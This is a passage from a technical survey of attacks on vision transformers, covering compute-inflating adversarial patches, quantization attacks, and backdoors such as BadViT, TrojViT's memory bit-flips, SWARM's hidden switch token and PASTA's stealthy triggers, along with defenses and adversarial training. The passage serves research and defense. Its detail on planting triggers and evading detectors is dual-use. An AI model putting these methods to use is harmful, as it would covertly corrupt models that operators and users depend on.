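In all three methods, the decision has usable gradients with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can use PGD to increase the amount of computation instead of the classification loss.

### What restored tokens cost

Suppose pruning has left DeiT-S with 99 of its 197 tokens at some layer, and an attack restores the other 98. Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of dot products per head rises from 99² = 9,801 to 197² = 38,809, almost four times as many. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so its cost only doubles. For n tokens with d entries each, a layer needs about

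12nd² + 2n²d

operations, where 2n²d is the cost of attention between tokens. DeiT-S has d = 384, so the total rises from 183 million to 378 million, or 2.07 times.

The squared term accounts for 8% of the full layer's computation at this image size, but it would account for 64% for a 1,024-pixel image with 4,097 tokens. Restoring dropped tokens could therefore add much more computation in models that process large images. Twelve full layers of DeiT-S take about 4.5 billion operations. Papers usually report this in GFLOPs (billions of operations per image) and round the model's total to 4.6.

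### SlowFormer: one adversarial patch for every image

*SlowFormer* (Navaneet, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has the trained model but can only paste an adversarial patch onto its inputs. The patch usually measures 64 by 64 pixels and sits in the top left corner, where it covers 16 of the 196 image patches. The attacker trains it on one set of images and uses it unchanged on new ones.

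The objective depends on the pruning method. For A-ViT and AdaViT, SlowFormer reverses the sign of the penalties that taught the model to save computation. For ATS, it minimizes

L = Σᵢ (aᵢ − 1/N)²

where aᵢ is the class token's attention to token i and N is the number of tokens. This loss is lowest when attention is spread evenly, so that ATS keeps as many tokens as possible.

Attention-Fool instead draws attention to one token. An adversarial patch that changes the label can therefore make a pruned model faster. Navaneet and colleagues trained an ordinary patch to cause wrong answers, and it reduced the computation of ViT-S with ATS from 3.1 to 2.4 GFLOPs.

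The size of the adversarial patch matters more than its location. On ViT-Tiny with A-ViT, the 64-pixel patch undid all of the compute savings at each of five random locations. A 32-pixel patch undid 90%, and a patch that covered a single image patch undid 27%.

### DeSparsify: a slight change to each image

Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, use PGD with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and usually compute a new perturbation for every image, which takes 11 to 22 seconds. The loss has two parts:

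L = L_atk + λL_cls

L_atk pushes A-ViT's accumulated halting scores toward zero, AdaViT's decisions toward "keep", or ATS's scores toward equality. L_cls penalizes changes to the model's original output. Removing L_cls from the attack on ATS lowered accuracy to about 20% but barely changed the operation count, so the attacker can preserve the model's predictions with little loss of attack strength.

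The table compares the two attacks on models with the same architecture, which use 4.6 GFLOPs without pruning. The operation counts come from the August 2026 survey by Goyal and colleagues. The percentages show how much of the savings each attack undid:

(F_attack − F_clean) / (F_full − F_clean)

For DeSparsify on ATS, this is (4.2 − 3.1) / (4.6 − 3.1) = 73%.

| Efficient model | GFLOPs, no attack | GFLOPs, SlowFormer | GFLOPs, DeSparsify | Accuracy lost, SlowFormer | Accuracy lost, DeSparsify |
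|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.70 | 4.60 (100%) | 4.60 (100%) | 76.5 points | 1.0 point |
| ATS | 3.10 | 4.00 (60%) | 4.20 (73%) | 78.2 points | 0.3 points |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.20 (40%) | 3.27 (43%) | 76.9 points | 1.1 points |

The survey reports accuracy losses for DeSparsify that match a test with a budget of 32/255, but operation counts that match the test at 16/255. The last column therefore uses the losses Yehezkel and colleagues measured at 16/255.

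SlowFormer causes large accuracy losses partly because its default objective ignores the label. When Navaneet and colleagues added a term to preserve accuracy, their patch still undid 92% of A-ViT's savings on ViT-Tiny, and accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 68.5%. Accuracy may be easier to preserve on A-ViT than on other efficient models. Yehezkel and colleagues also trained a universal patch with a label-preserving loss, and accuracy under attack was 71.0% for A-ViT, 20.0% for AdaViT and 4.6% for ATS. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would probably do better with slight changes to the image than with a patch.

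AdaViT kept more of its computational savings, partly because some of its decisions depend little on the image. Yehezkel and colleagues found that AdaViT used no tokens in three of its twelve blocks, even on clean images, and their attack couldn't reactivate those blocks. Even when Navaneet and colleagues let their patch cover the entire image, their attack reached only 4.18 GFLOPs.

Both attacks work best when the attacker knows the pruning method. DeSparsify's perturbations transferred poorly between most pairs of methods. Training one perturbation against all three methods at once solved much of this problem and undid 93% of the savings on A-ViT, 50% on ATS and 38% on AdaViT. The attacker then needs only a list of likely methods and access to models that use them. A single perturbation for all images was much weaker and undid between 14% and 25% of the savings.

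### From operations to energy and delay

How much an attack increases computation depends on both the share of savings it undoes and how much the model was saving. For A-ViT in the table, undoing 100% of the savings means 24% more operations. On the small CIFAR-10 images, where A-ViT normally drops most tokens by the second layer, SlowFormer undid only 41% of the savings but raised computation from 0.11 to 0.58 GFLOPs, more than fivefold. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) points out that the model's maximum energy consumption limits attacks of this type. In operations, that maximum is the number the model performs without pruning.

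Operation counts also don't translate directly into energy or time. Navaneet and colleagues measured neither. Yehezkel and colleagues measured both, but only for ATS, because their versions of A-ViT and AdaViT set dropped tokens to zero and still processed them, which left no savings for an attack to remove.

With ATS on DeiT-S, DeSparsify raised memory use by 37%, energy by 72% and processing time by 8%. The energy figure looks unreliable, because with twice the perturbation budget the attack restored more tokens but raised energy by only 25%. On the smaller DeiT-T, random noise raised energy by 53% but the operation count by only about 7%. The memory figures are more consistent, with increases of 26%, 37% and 45% at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

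Pruning with ATS slowed the model even on clean images, which took 12.8 milliseconds with ATS and 10.9 without it. The attack raised the time to 13.8 milliseconds. Fayyaz and colleagues had measured a speedup on different hardware, from 1,010 to 1,403 images per second. An operator should check that pruning saves time on the actual device before worrying about an attack that reverses the saving.

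Gu and colleagues add that extra computation causes a failure only if the system has too little spare capacity. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one, so a delay of one millisecond may be harmless. Small increases matter more when a system runs on a battery, because they add up. Navaneet and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that draws about 100 watts, where an extra 20 watts would cut battery life from 12 hours to about 10. But they get the 20 watts by assuming that the robot has two computing cards of about that power. If the attack has to bring the second card into full use, it must roughly double the computation, and the largest increase in the table is 45%.

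### QuantAttack: forcing high-precision arithmetic

Quantization saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits. For each input, the method LLM.int8() multiplies most columns of a layer's input matrix in 8-bit arithmetic, but uses 16 bits for any column that contains a value larger than 6. *QuantAttack* (Baras, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) perturbs the image so that more columns contain such a value and so need 16 bits, with a second loss term to preserve the label.

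At a budget of 16/255, the attack raised the number of high-precision columns in ViT-B about 17-fold, but memory use rose by only 17%, time by 9% and energy by 7%. The model gave its original answer on 90% of the images.

One attacked image can also increase the computing resources needed to process other people's images in the same batch. LLM.int8() stacks the images in a batch into one matrix, so a single large value switches its column to 16 bits for all of them. One attacked image raised memory use by 11.7% in a batch of two and by 3.5% in a batch of 16. ATS has a similar weakness in principle, because Fayyaz and colleagues describe a batch mode that keeps the same number of positions for every image, set by the image that needs the most. However, the layers that process tokens separately can skip the empty positions, so the extra computation would fall mainly on attention.

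### Defenses and what they cost

The defenses either train the model to resist, clean the image or limit the work.

Navaneet and colleagues tried adversarial training on ViT-Tiny with A-ViT. They kept a growing pool of adversarial patches, pasted a random one onto each training image, and paused five times per epoch to train a new patch. This lowered computation under attack from 1.26 to 1.01 GFLOPs, compared with 0.87 for the original model on clean images. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.7% to 65.8%. They don't report the defended model's computation or accuracy on clean images, so the defense's effect on either is unknown.

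In *MOAT*, Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) process the image without changing the model. Their defense randomly resizes the image by up to 10%, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood and applies JPEG compression. They tested it against DeSparsify on 500 images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. On DeiT-S with ATS, the attack raised computation from 3.12 to 3.98 GFLOPs, and the defense reduced it to 3.26.

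The defense also lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 76.5%. In the same test, a DeiT-Tiny without pruning reached 78.8% with 1.23 GFLOPs. An operator could therefore get higher accuracy with less than half the computation by switching to DeiT-Tiny, and no input could raise its operation count. A milder version of the defense kept 79.1% accuracy, barely more than DeiT-Tiny, but the attack undid 12.1% of the savings, compared with 7.5% under the stronger version.

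Goyal and colleagues argue that random resizing and JPEG rounding make adaptive attacks difficult, but they didn't test one, and the usual techniques for such attacks can handle both obstacles. Their results therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the defense. Cleaning the image with a diffusion model would be self-defeating, since the version they examined adds 594 GFLOPs to a model that needs 4.54.

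A fixed limit on tokens is a more direct solution. Yehezkel and colleagues capped each block at the average number of tokens it used on a separate set of clean images. If a block exceeded its cap, they dropped either the lowest-scoring tokens or random ones. The table shows the effect on DeiT-S.

| Efficient model | GFLOPs under attack, no cap | Cap, drop lowest-scoring | Cap, drop at random | Clean accuracy, lowest-scoring | Clean accuracy, random |
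|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 4.60 | 3.95 | 3.57 | unchanged | −0.6 points |
| ATS | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.04 | +0.3 points | −1.2 points |
| AdaViT | 3.27 | 2.36 | 2.16 | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |

Dropping the lowest-scoring tokens removed nearly all of the attack's effect on ATS and AdaViT without lowering average accuracy. It was less effective on A-ViT, where dropping tokens at random worked better. Capping the number of tokens near the average could still hurt accuracy on crowded scenes, which need more tokens than most images, and this loss might not show up in average accuracy on ImageNet.

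Stricter caps reduce accuracy more. ATS already has a built-in maximum, K, but both attacks were tested with K at its highest setting, 197, which limits nothing. Fayyaz and colleagues found that a fine-tuned DeiT-S with K set to 48 in one layer needed 2 GFLOPs and reached about 75% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for the full model.

A cap on the number of tokens kept limits computation even when the attacker knows about it, provided the software actually skips the dropped tokens. Neither adversarial training nor image processing can guarantee such a limit. The cap doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because an attacker could try to make background tokens score highly so that the cap removes the useful ones and accuracy falls. Yehezkel and colleagues report accuracy with the cap only for clean images, so their experiment doesn't test this attack.

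Baras and colleagues applied the same idea to quantization by limiting high-precision multiplications. This removed about 85% of the increase that QuantAttack caused, without lowering accuracy on clean images. The right limit depends on the model and the system that runs it.

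## Backdoors: triggers planted in training data or stored weights

Unlike the attacks described so far, which exploit weaknesses a model already has, a backdoor attack creates a new weakness by teaching the model to link a trigger with a class the attacker chooses. In this section, the attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to that class. The attacker also has to keep clean accuracy close to its original level, or the model's owner may notice the tampering.

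Some attackers can alter only the training data. In BadViT (2023), the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels, but does not run the training. In *You Are Catching My Attention*, by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, the attacker also has the pretrained model's weights and uses them to design the trigger. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, by Li, He and colleagues (2024), studies datasets that contain several kinds of trigger, possibly from several attackers.

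An attacker who controls training or fine-tuning can also choose the loss. In *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2026), the attacker is a provider that publishes a backdoored model. In the SWARM attack from *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai et al., 2024), the attacker is a cloud service that adapts a model for its customers. *DBIA* (Lv, Ma et al., 2021) fine-tunes a finished model without any data from the model's task.

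An attacker can also plant a backdoor while the model is in use by flipping bits in the weights stored in the computer's memory, as *TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) describes.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Data the attacker needs | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Some training images and their labels | Part of the pretraining data | New content in one image patch |
| Multi-trigger | Some training images and their labels | The images to poison | Up to ten kinds in one dataset |
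| DBIA | Fine-tuning of a finished model | Unrelated images | A square of 48 by 48 pixels |
| SWARM | Tuning for a customer, and the running service | The customer's training images | A slight change to the whole image |
| PASTA | All of training | The training data | A faint change to one or more image patches |
| TrojViT | Weights in memory | 384 test images | Changed pixels in one to nine image patches |

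Apart from multi-trigger attacks, which can use ready-made patterns, all of these require access to the model's weights.

### BadViT: a trigger that attracts attention

Yuan and colleagues first compared simple triggers on ViTs and CNNs. They poisoned 10% of the ImageNet training images and fine-tuned each model for one epoch. A white square that exactly covered one image patch succeeded on 96.3% of images for both DeiT-T and DeiT-S. When they moved the square 8 pixels horizontally and vertically, so that it overlapped four image patches, the rates fell to 91.1% and 94.0%. Two ResNets showed no such drop.

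The ViTs were less vulnerable when the trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image. At the lower of two strengths, the attack succeeded on about 95% of images for the ResNets and 21% for the DeiTs. Doubling the strength during training raised the success rates on the DeiTs above 91%, so their advantage was limited to very faint triggers.

BadViT therefore confines its trigger to a single image patch and optimizes the pixels to attract attention. Let Aₗ(k) be the attention that image patch k receives in layer l, averaged over the tokens. The attack minimizes

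L = −Σₗ log Aₗ(k)

by taking PGD steps on the pixels of patch k while the weights stay fixed. It goes through the training images repeatedly, so that one trigger works on all of them.

BadViT uses the logarithm of the attention weight, which avoids the small gradients that weakened Patch-Fool's attention term. When a token's attention weight a is small, raising its score before softmax barely changes a, but it changes log a at a rate of 1 − a, which is close to one. BadViT therefore has a useful gradient from the start, as Attention-Fool does.

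The attacker's class doesn't appear in this loss. The trigger caused unmodified DeiT models to predict that class on at most 0.02% of images. The association between the trigger and the class comes from the poisoned data, in which the attacker pastes the trigger onto images and relabels them, in this case as "bullfrog".

One pass of fine-tuning with 10% of the images poisoned gave the backdoor a 100% success rate on all three DeiT models. Clean accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2% on DeiT-T but fell from 79.7% to 79.2% on DeiT-S and from 81.7% to 81.0% on DeiT-B. Three LeViT models, which combine attention with convolutions, lost 1.2 to 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

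The optimized trigger also needs much less poisoned data than the white square. The table gives success rates on DeiT-T.

| Share of training images poisoned | BadViT | White square |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 96.3% |
| 2% | 100% | 94.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.02% |
| 0.2% | 95.3% | 0.02% |

The smallest share, 0.2%, is about 2,600 ImageNet images. A trigger of just 4 by 4 pixels succeeded on 99.87% of images when 10% of the training set was poisoned.

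In this threat model, the attacker doesn't decide how long training lasts. After ten passes, the attack's success rate was still about 100%, but the three DeiT models had lost 4 to 7 points of clean accuracy, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the target class. An owner who trains that long might discard the model for its lower accuracy without discovering the backdoor.

The standard trigger looks like a small mosaic. Yuan and colleagues also made fainter versions by limiting the size of the change and blending it into the image, and these still succeeded on at least 98% of images. Someone inspecting the data could still detect the attack from the wrong labels. In a further test on CIFAR-10, the attacker kept all labels correct and added the visible trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class. Poisoning a tenth of that class gave a success rate of 95.7%.

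### TrojViT: flipping bits in memory

RowHammer is a technique for changing data in memory without writing to it. The attacker flips a bit by reading neighboring memory cells often enough and in the right pattern. Each flip takes effort and could expose the attack, so TrojViT tries to plant a backdoor with as few flips as possible. The attacker has to know the model's architecture, its weights and where the weights are in memory.

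The attack designs the trigger first. It ranks the image patches by how strongly their pixels affect the loss for the attacker's class:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢⱼ is color value j in image patch i. The trigger occupies the patches with the highest scores, which don't have to be next to each other. In the main test on DeiT-S it uses nine, or 4.6% of the image. TrojViT then adjusts their pixels to minimize

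L_target − λ Σₗ log Sₗ

where L_target is the classification loss for the attacker's class, Sₗ is the total attention that the trigger's patches receive in layer l, and λ is usually 1. If the two gradients conflict, TrojViT removes the conflicting part of the attention gradient, as Patch-Fool does.

To plant the backdoor, TrojViT selects important weights in the last attention and classification layers. It fine-tunes them on a few hundred test images so that the model predicts the attacker's class when the trigger is present and the correct class otherwise. The attack drops from the selection any weight whose value changes by less than a threshold between updates. For DeiT-S on ImageNet, raising the threshold left fewer weights to modify.

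| Threshold | Weights changed | Bits flipped | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 384 | 1,650 | 99.98% | 79.23% |
| 0.0005 | 213 | 880 | 99.96% | 79.19% |
| 0.003 | 84 | 345 | 99.64% | 79.12% |

The original model had a clean accuracy of 79.47%. It has 22 million weights of 8 bits each, so the smallest version of the attack flips 345 of about 176 million bits. With 1,650 flipped bits, a trigger in one solid block succeeded on 94.69% of images and lowered clean accuracy to 74.96%. Spreading the trigger over the highest-ranked patches raised the success rate to 96.84% and clean accuracy to 77.49%. The attention loss accounts for the rest of the improvement.

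TrojViT's trigger works to some extent even without the backdoor, because it is designed around the class the attacker wants. It made the unmodified DeiT-S assign 31% of images to that class, but only 6% to 7% on larger models. Restoring the original weights would therefore not completely stop the attack. BadViT's trigger, by contrast, almost never produced the attacker's class on a clean model.

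If TrojViT changes bits only in memory, comparing the model file with the original won't reveal it, so an operator would have to check the loaded weights regularly. Zheng and colleagues propose storing the final classification layer as a product of several matrices, which forces the attacker to change more weights. On DeiT-S, this raised the number of changed weights from 213 to 320 and lowered the attack's success rate from 99.96% to 75.31%. The experiments measure what happens after the weights change, but on a real machine the attacker would also face the difficulty of flipping several hundred chosen bits.

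### Substitute images, switch tokens and multiple triggers

**DBIA** needs no data from the model's task. Lv and colleagues attacked ImageNet models using 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. They optimized a trigger to attract as much of the last layer's attention as possible, then labeled every triggered image with the target class. Training on a single label could make the model give that answer to everything, so they fine-tuned only the most strongly connected neurons in the last layer and limited how far each weight could move. The process took less than eight minutes on one graphics card. On ImageNet images, the backdoor succeeded 97.4% of the time for DeiT, 98.2% for Swin and 79.3% for ViT, and clean accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.2 points. On ResNet-50, the same approach succeeded only 34% of the time, and accuracy fell by 12 points.

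**SWARM** hides the backdoor while the customer tests the model. It targets prompt tuning, in which a service leaves a pretrained model's weights unchanged and adds a few learned tokens to its input, 50 in this case. The attacker also trains an extra "switch token". The model classifies images correctly, even those containing the trigger, until the attacker adds this token. It then assigns triggered images to the attacker's chosen class. A separate loss term keeps the features of clean images close to what they were without the token. Across 17 datasets, the attack succeeded on an average of 97.9% of triggered images. Average clean accuracy was 60.0% with the switch token, compared with 61.5% for a model tuned without the attack. Yang and colleagues tested a detector called Scale-Up on the model without the switch token, and it did no better than chance. Retuning the prompt tokens on clean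 images also left the success rate above 96%, since the attacker can attach the switch token afterward. To detect the backdoor, a customer would have to test the live service while the switch token is attached.

**Multi-trigger attacks** undermine defenses that look for one unusually strong shortcut from a trigger to a class. Li and colleagues tested ten kinds of trigger on two CNNs and two ViTs. They poisoned separate groups of images in parallel, added triggers one after another, or merged several into one pattern. Different triggers could coexist, and one could activate another's backdoor. A later trigger sometimes overwrote an earlier one, even with only 0.2% or 0.5% of the data poisoned. Four detection methods had some success when every trigger led to the same class, but struggled when the classes differed. None of four removal methods fully eliminated any of the ten triggers. Since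 the tests covered both architectures, they point to a weakness in the defenses more than in ViTs.

### PASTA: a trigger that works in any position

BadViT's attacker normally puts the trigger in the same place during training and use. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet with a faint trigger in a central image patch, then tested the trigger in each of the 196 positions. The average success rate was 79.8%, although the trigger worked poorly in the corners. On a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, moving a trigger by a few pixels disabled it, and the average success rate was about 10%, roughly chance with ten classes.

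Liu and colleagues call this the trigger radiating effect and attribute it to self-attention. A ViT's patch embedding probably contributes too. It multiplies every image patch by the same matrix, so the trigger adds the same vector to a token wherever it appears, and only the position embedding differs. Position still matters, though, because a faint trigger trained in the top left corner worked well only in its own row and column.

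Not every trigger spreads this way on a ViT. BadNets, an older attack with a fixed pattern, succeeded on 99.9% of ImageNet images when the trigger was in its original position, but its success rate averaged only 1.2% across all positions.

A stronger trigger spreads further, with the average success rate rising from 67.0% to 98.9% as the trigger's ℓ2 size rose from 0.5 to 4. Training a trigger of size 1 in two positions also raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points, unless both positions were corners. PASTA trains the trigger in multiple positions so that the trigger can stay faint. For each poisoned image, it chooses one of five inner positions, each with probability 1/6, or one of the four corners, each with probability 1/24.

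The attack aims for two kinds of stealth. Visual stealth means that a person can't see the trigger. Attention stealth means that a map of the model's attention looks almost the same with and without it, which should help against defenses that search for unusual attention. In outline, PASTA minimizes

L = L_clean + L_backdoor + α L_attention + β L_visual

The first two terms are the ordinary classification losses on clean and triggered images. L_attention is the distance between an image's attention maps with and without the trigger, and L_visual is the ℓ2 norm of the trigger. The best trigger and the best weights depend on each other, so PASTA alternates between three rounds of updating the trigger and five of updating the weights.

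The average success rate across positions ranged from 97.7% on ImageNet to 99.99% on CIFAR-100, with a mean of 99.13% over four datasets. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on three datasets but fell from 77.3% to 73.4% on ImageNet.

BadViT's trigger also worked in any position, averaging at least 99.8% success on every dataset. PASTA's advantage is its fainter trigger. On ImageNet, PASTA's trigger had an ℓ2 size of 2.3 and shifted the attention map by 0.37, compared with 209 and 8.9 for BadViT's. The comparison used BadViT's visible mosaic rather than its fainter versions, so it exaggerates the difference between the two approaches.

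### Dropping, shuffling and blocking image patches

Two defenses for ViTs try to find or disable a planted trigger in the incoming image, which is a narrower task than detecting adversarial patches in general. One, developed by Doan and colleagues, drops or shuffles image patches many times, counts how often the predicted label changes, and flags images with unusual counts. Dropping the patch that contains the trigger should return the image to its true class, so its label should change more often than a clean image's. Shuffling scrambles the object but leaves the trigger intact, so the label should change less often.

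Liu and colleagues measured how often attacks still succeeded after these operations, using ten ImageNet classes.

| Attack | Dropping | Shuffling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 54.2% | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| TrojViT | 74.0% | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| DBIA | 96.4% | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| PASTA, one copy, fixed position | 38.2% | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| PASTA, ten copies, fixed positions | 92.6% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
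| PASTA, twenty copies, random positions | 96.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% |

A single copy of PASTA's trigger is easier to disrupt than BadViT's, but the attacker can add more copies because the trigger works in almost any position. If a defense drops half of the image patches at random, it removes a single copy half of the time, but it removes all of ten copies only about once in 1,000 attempts.

More copies of the trigger make the attack easier to see. Ten non-overlapping copies have about 3.2 (√10) times the ℓ2 norm of one. That is still far smaller than BadViT's visible trigger, but the published stealth measurements used only one copy, so they don't apply to the version of PASTA that gets past this defense.

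Used as a detector, the defense did little better than flagging images at random. Averaged over all the attacks and datasets, it flagged 10.3% of triggered images and 9.8% of clean ones. It caught 73.4% of CIFAR-10 images with a single copy of PASTA's trigger, but only 4.0% of those with ten copies. Yuan and colleagues had also found it ineffective against BadViT. The settings that caught 99.6% of triggered images also flagged 99.6% of clean ones. (Their table labels the second figure a true negative rate, but their text describes it as false alarms.) Evading this detector is therefore not strong evidence of PASTA's stealth.

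The other defense, by Subramanya and colleagues, covers the most attended region of the image with a black patch before classification, on the assumption that this region contains the trigger. Against BadNets on ImageNet, it lowered the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 3.0%. BadViT still succeeded on 98.4% of images, even though its trigger is built to attract attention. The patch must often have missed the trigger or left enough of it visible for the attack to work.

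With one copy of the trigger in a fixed position, PASTA succeeded on 96.5% of ImageNet images despite the black patch, and on 56% to 61% of images in the other three datasets. With ten copies, it succeeded on at least 99.99% of images in all four datasets, since one black patch can't cover every copy. The defense also lowered the PASTA model's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 73.4% to 62.2%.

Ordinary blurring sometimes worked better than either ViT-specific defense. On the ten ImageNet classes, a blur over 5 by 5 pixels lowered PASTA's success rate from 100% to 1.2% for one fixed copy and 5.7% for twenty random copies. Clean accuracy fell by about one point or less. Blurring was less effective on CIFAR-10, where ten fixed copies still succeeded on 82.2% of images. An attacker who expects blurring could apply it while optimizing the trigger, but these tests didn't cover that case.

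### How a trigger appears inside the model

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for triggers in the model's internal values instead of the image. They used ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses. With 1% of the training data poisoned, some attacks on these models had success rates of only 40% to 70%, and one that hides its trigger in an image's low frequencies stayed below 5% on every available ViT.

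The method compares images with and without the trigger. If x and x′ are such a pair, and xˡ and x′ˡ are the model's internal values for them after layer l, then

rˡ = average of (x′ˡ − xˡ) over all pairs

is the backdoor direction for that layer. Suppose the average values of two entries are 1 and 3 without the trigger and 5 and 3 with it. The direction is then (4, 0), so the trigger affects only the first entry.

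To test whether this direction causes the misclassification, Karayalçin and colleagues added it to the tokens of clean images. Across 33 backdoored models, this sent 93.7% of the images to the attacker's class, nearly as many as the trigger did. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct class in 53.8% of cases. Changing only the class token was less effective.

They also removed the direction from the weights. If r has length one and W is a matrix whose output is added to the tokens, the new matrix is

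W_new = W − r rᵀ W

Since rᵀr = 1, multiplying by rᵀ gives rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, so the matrix's output has no component along r and is unchanged in all other directions. This lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one exception was on CIFAR-100, where an attack that blends a fixed picture into the image remained effective. After the edit, the models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly. Part of the gap to clean accuracy is probably due to the trigger distorting the image.

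Finding the direction requires knowing the trigger, so this is not yet a practical defense. Three attacks change the whole image slightly, for instance by warping it (WaNet) or reducing the number of color levels (BPP). Their backdoor direction reaches the class token in earlier layers than that of a fixed pattern. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a ViT can recognize the slight change in each token separately, but needs more layers to combine a fixed pattern, which looks different in different positions.

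The backdoor direction also connects backdoors with ordinary adversarial examples. Running PGD on triggered CIFAR-100 images with a budget of 8/255 returned roughly 20% to 50% of them to their original class. In the later layers, the change PGD caused pointed strongly against the backdoor direction, so PGD was partly undoing the trigger's effect.

These findings may help explain why defenses built for CNNs are less effective on ViTs, a drop that Karayalçin and colleagues report from BackdoorBench. Many of those defenses look for suspicious neurons or convolutional channels. A standard ViT has no convolutional channels in its Transformer layers, and a feature can be a direction spread across many entries of a token's vector, so removing individual neurons may damage ordinary features before it removes the backdoor.

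Pruning experiments fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues adapted a CNN defense to a small ViT with PASTA's backdoor and removed 10% of the neurons in its fully connected layers. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 27.6%, while the attack success rate fell by only 10.6 points. Yuan and colleagues used another method to prune a model with BadViT's backdoor. The attack success rate stayed above 85% until they had removed 90% of the neurons, at which point clean accuracy also dropped sharply.

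Neural Cleanse was unreliable on ViTs, even though it doesn't depend on convolutional channels. For each class, it searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model predict that class. Yuan and colleagues found that it flagged a BadViT model as suspicious but named the wrong target class. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it detected BadNets and BadViT but missed DBIA, PASTA and, narrowly, TrojViT.

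Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. They compared each class's row in the final classification layer with the weights of the early layers, and looked for one class with far more strong matches than any other. The test takes about a minute and needs no images or knowledge of the trigger. It easily identified WaNet and BPP and gave borderline results for SSBA, the third subtle attack, but it failed on localized triggers such as TrojanNN's. BadViT, TrojViT and PASTA also use localized triggers. An attacker who controls training could probably learn to avoid the test.

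## Adversarial training: learning from attacked images

Adversarial training attacks a model while it learns and trains it on the attacked images. Its goal is to find weights θ that solve

minimize over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), where each ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. In the inner problem, δᵢ is the change that raises the loss most on image i. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real network, so training uses PGD to approximate the solution.

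Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, used ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add a random number between −ε and ε to every color value.
2. Take ten PGD steps on the images, each of which runs the model forward and backward once. The weights stay fixed throughout.
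3. Run the model forward and backward once more on the finished images, this time to get the gradient for the weights, and update the weights.

A ten-step attack adds ten forward and ten backward passes to the one of each in an ordinary training step. The attack's backward passes take less compute than the ordinary one because they only need gradients for the layers' inputs, not for the weights. If a forward pass and each half of an ordinary backward pass take one unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes 3 units and an adversarial one takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, or 7.7 times as much. On ImageNet, researchers usually save time by using fewer attack steps. Mo and colleagues used five, and Singh and colleagues used two.

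### What ViTs need that CNNs don't

Mo and colleagues tested training choices on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The most important was gradient clipping, which shrinks the weight gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 1. Without clipping, the gradients of ViT-B and DeiT-S exploded early in training, and both models ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance with ten classes. With clipping, ViT-B reached 48.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and DeiT-S reached 47.3%. Clipping made almost no difference to ResNet-50.

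ViTs also benefited from pretraining on clean images, which raised robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. A ViT-B that started from random weights couldn't fit even its training images, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy on them. Pretraining on 14 million images was no better than on ImageNet's 1.3 million.

Not all the usual ways of training ViTs carried over to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 49.1% with SGD, a simple optimizer common for CNNs, and at most 46.8% with AdamW, the standard choice for ViTs. On Imagenette, the two optimizers performed almost equally. Blending training images or pasting parts of one into another helped, but RandAugment, a stronger set of random alterations, hurt, as did doubling the training time. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) also identifies strong augmentation as a problem. The standard ViT recipe worked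 well for adversarial training of ResNet-50 but poorly for XCiT, a ViT variant that computes attention between the entries of the tokens instead of between tokens. The poor results with this recipe had given the false impression that ViTs were unsuited to adversarial training.

Some of this advice doesn't seem to hold on the full ImageNet dataset. Reznik and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with AdamW and strong augmentation. It kept 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 34.6% for the best ImageNet ViT-B from Mo and colleagues, which was trained for ten epochs. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one choice, but AdamW and long training don't rule out a good result.

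### ARD and PRM: starting with weaker attacks

Mo and colleagues also proposed two methods that weaken the attack at the start of training. Attention Random Dropping (ARD) uses the fact that each ViT layer adds the output of its attention step, A(z), to its input z. The gradient can therefore flow back through the attention step or bypass it. ARD multiplies the first route by a random switch u:

u · ∂A/∂z + 1

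The switch is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. At the start p is 1, so the attack does not use attention at all. The probability then falls steadily to 0 over a warm-up of 5 to 20 epochs, after which training continues as usual. The transfer attack Pay No Attention also deletes gradients, but only those through the attention weights, and its purpose is to make images that fool other models.

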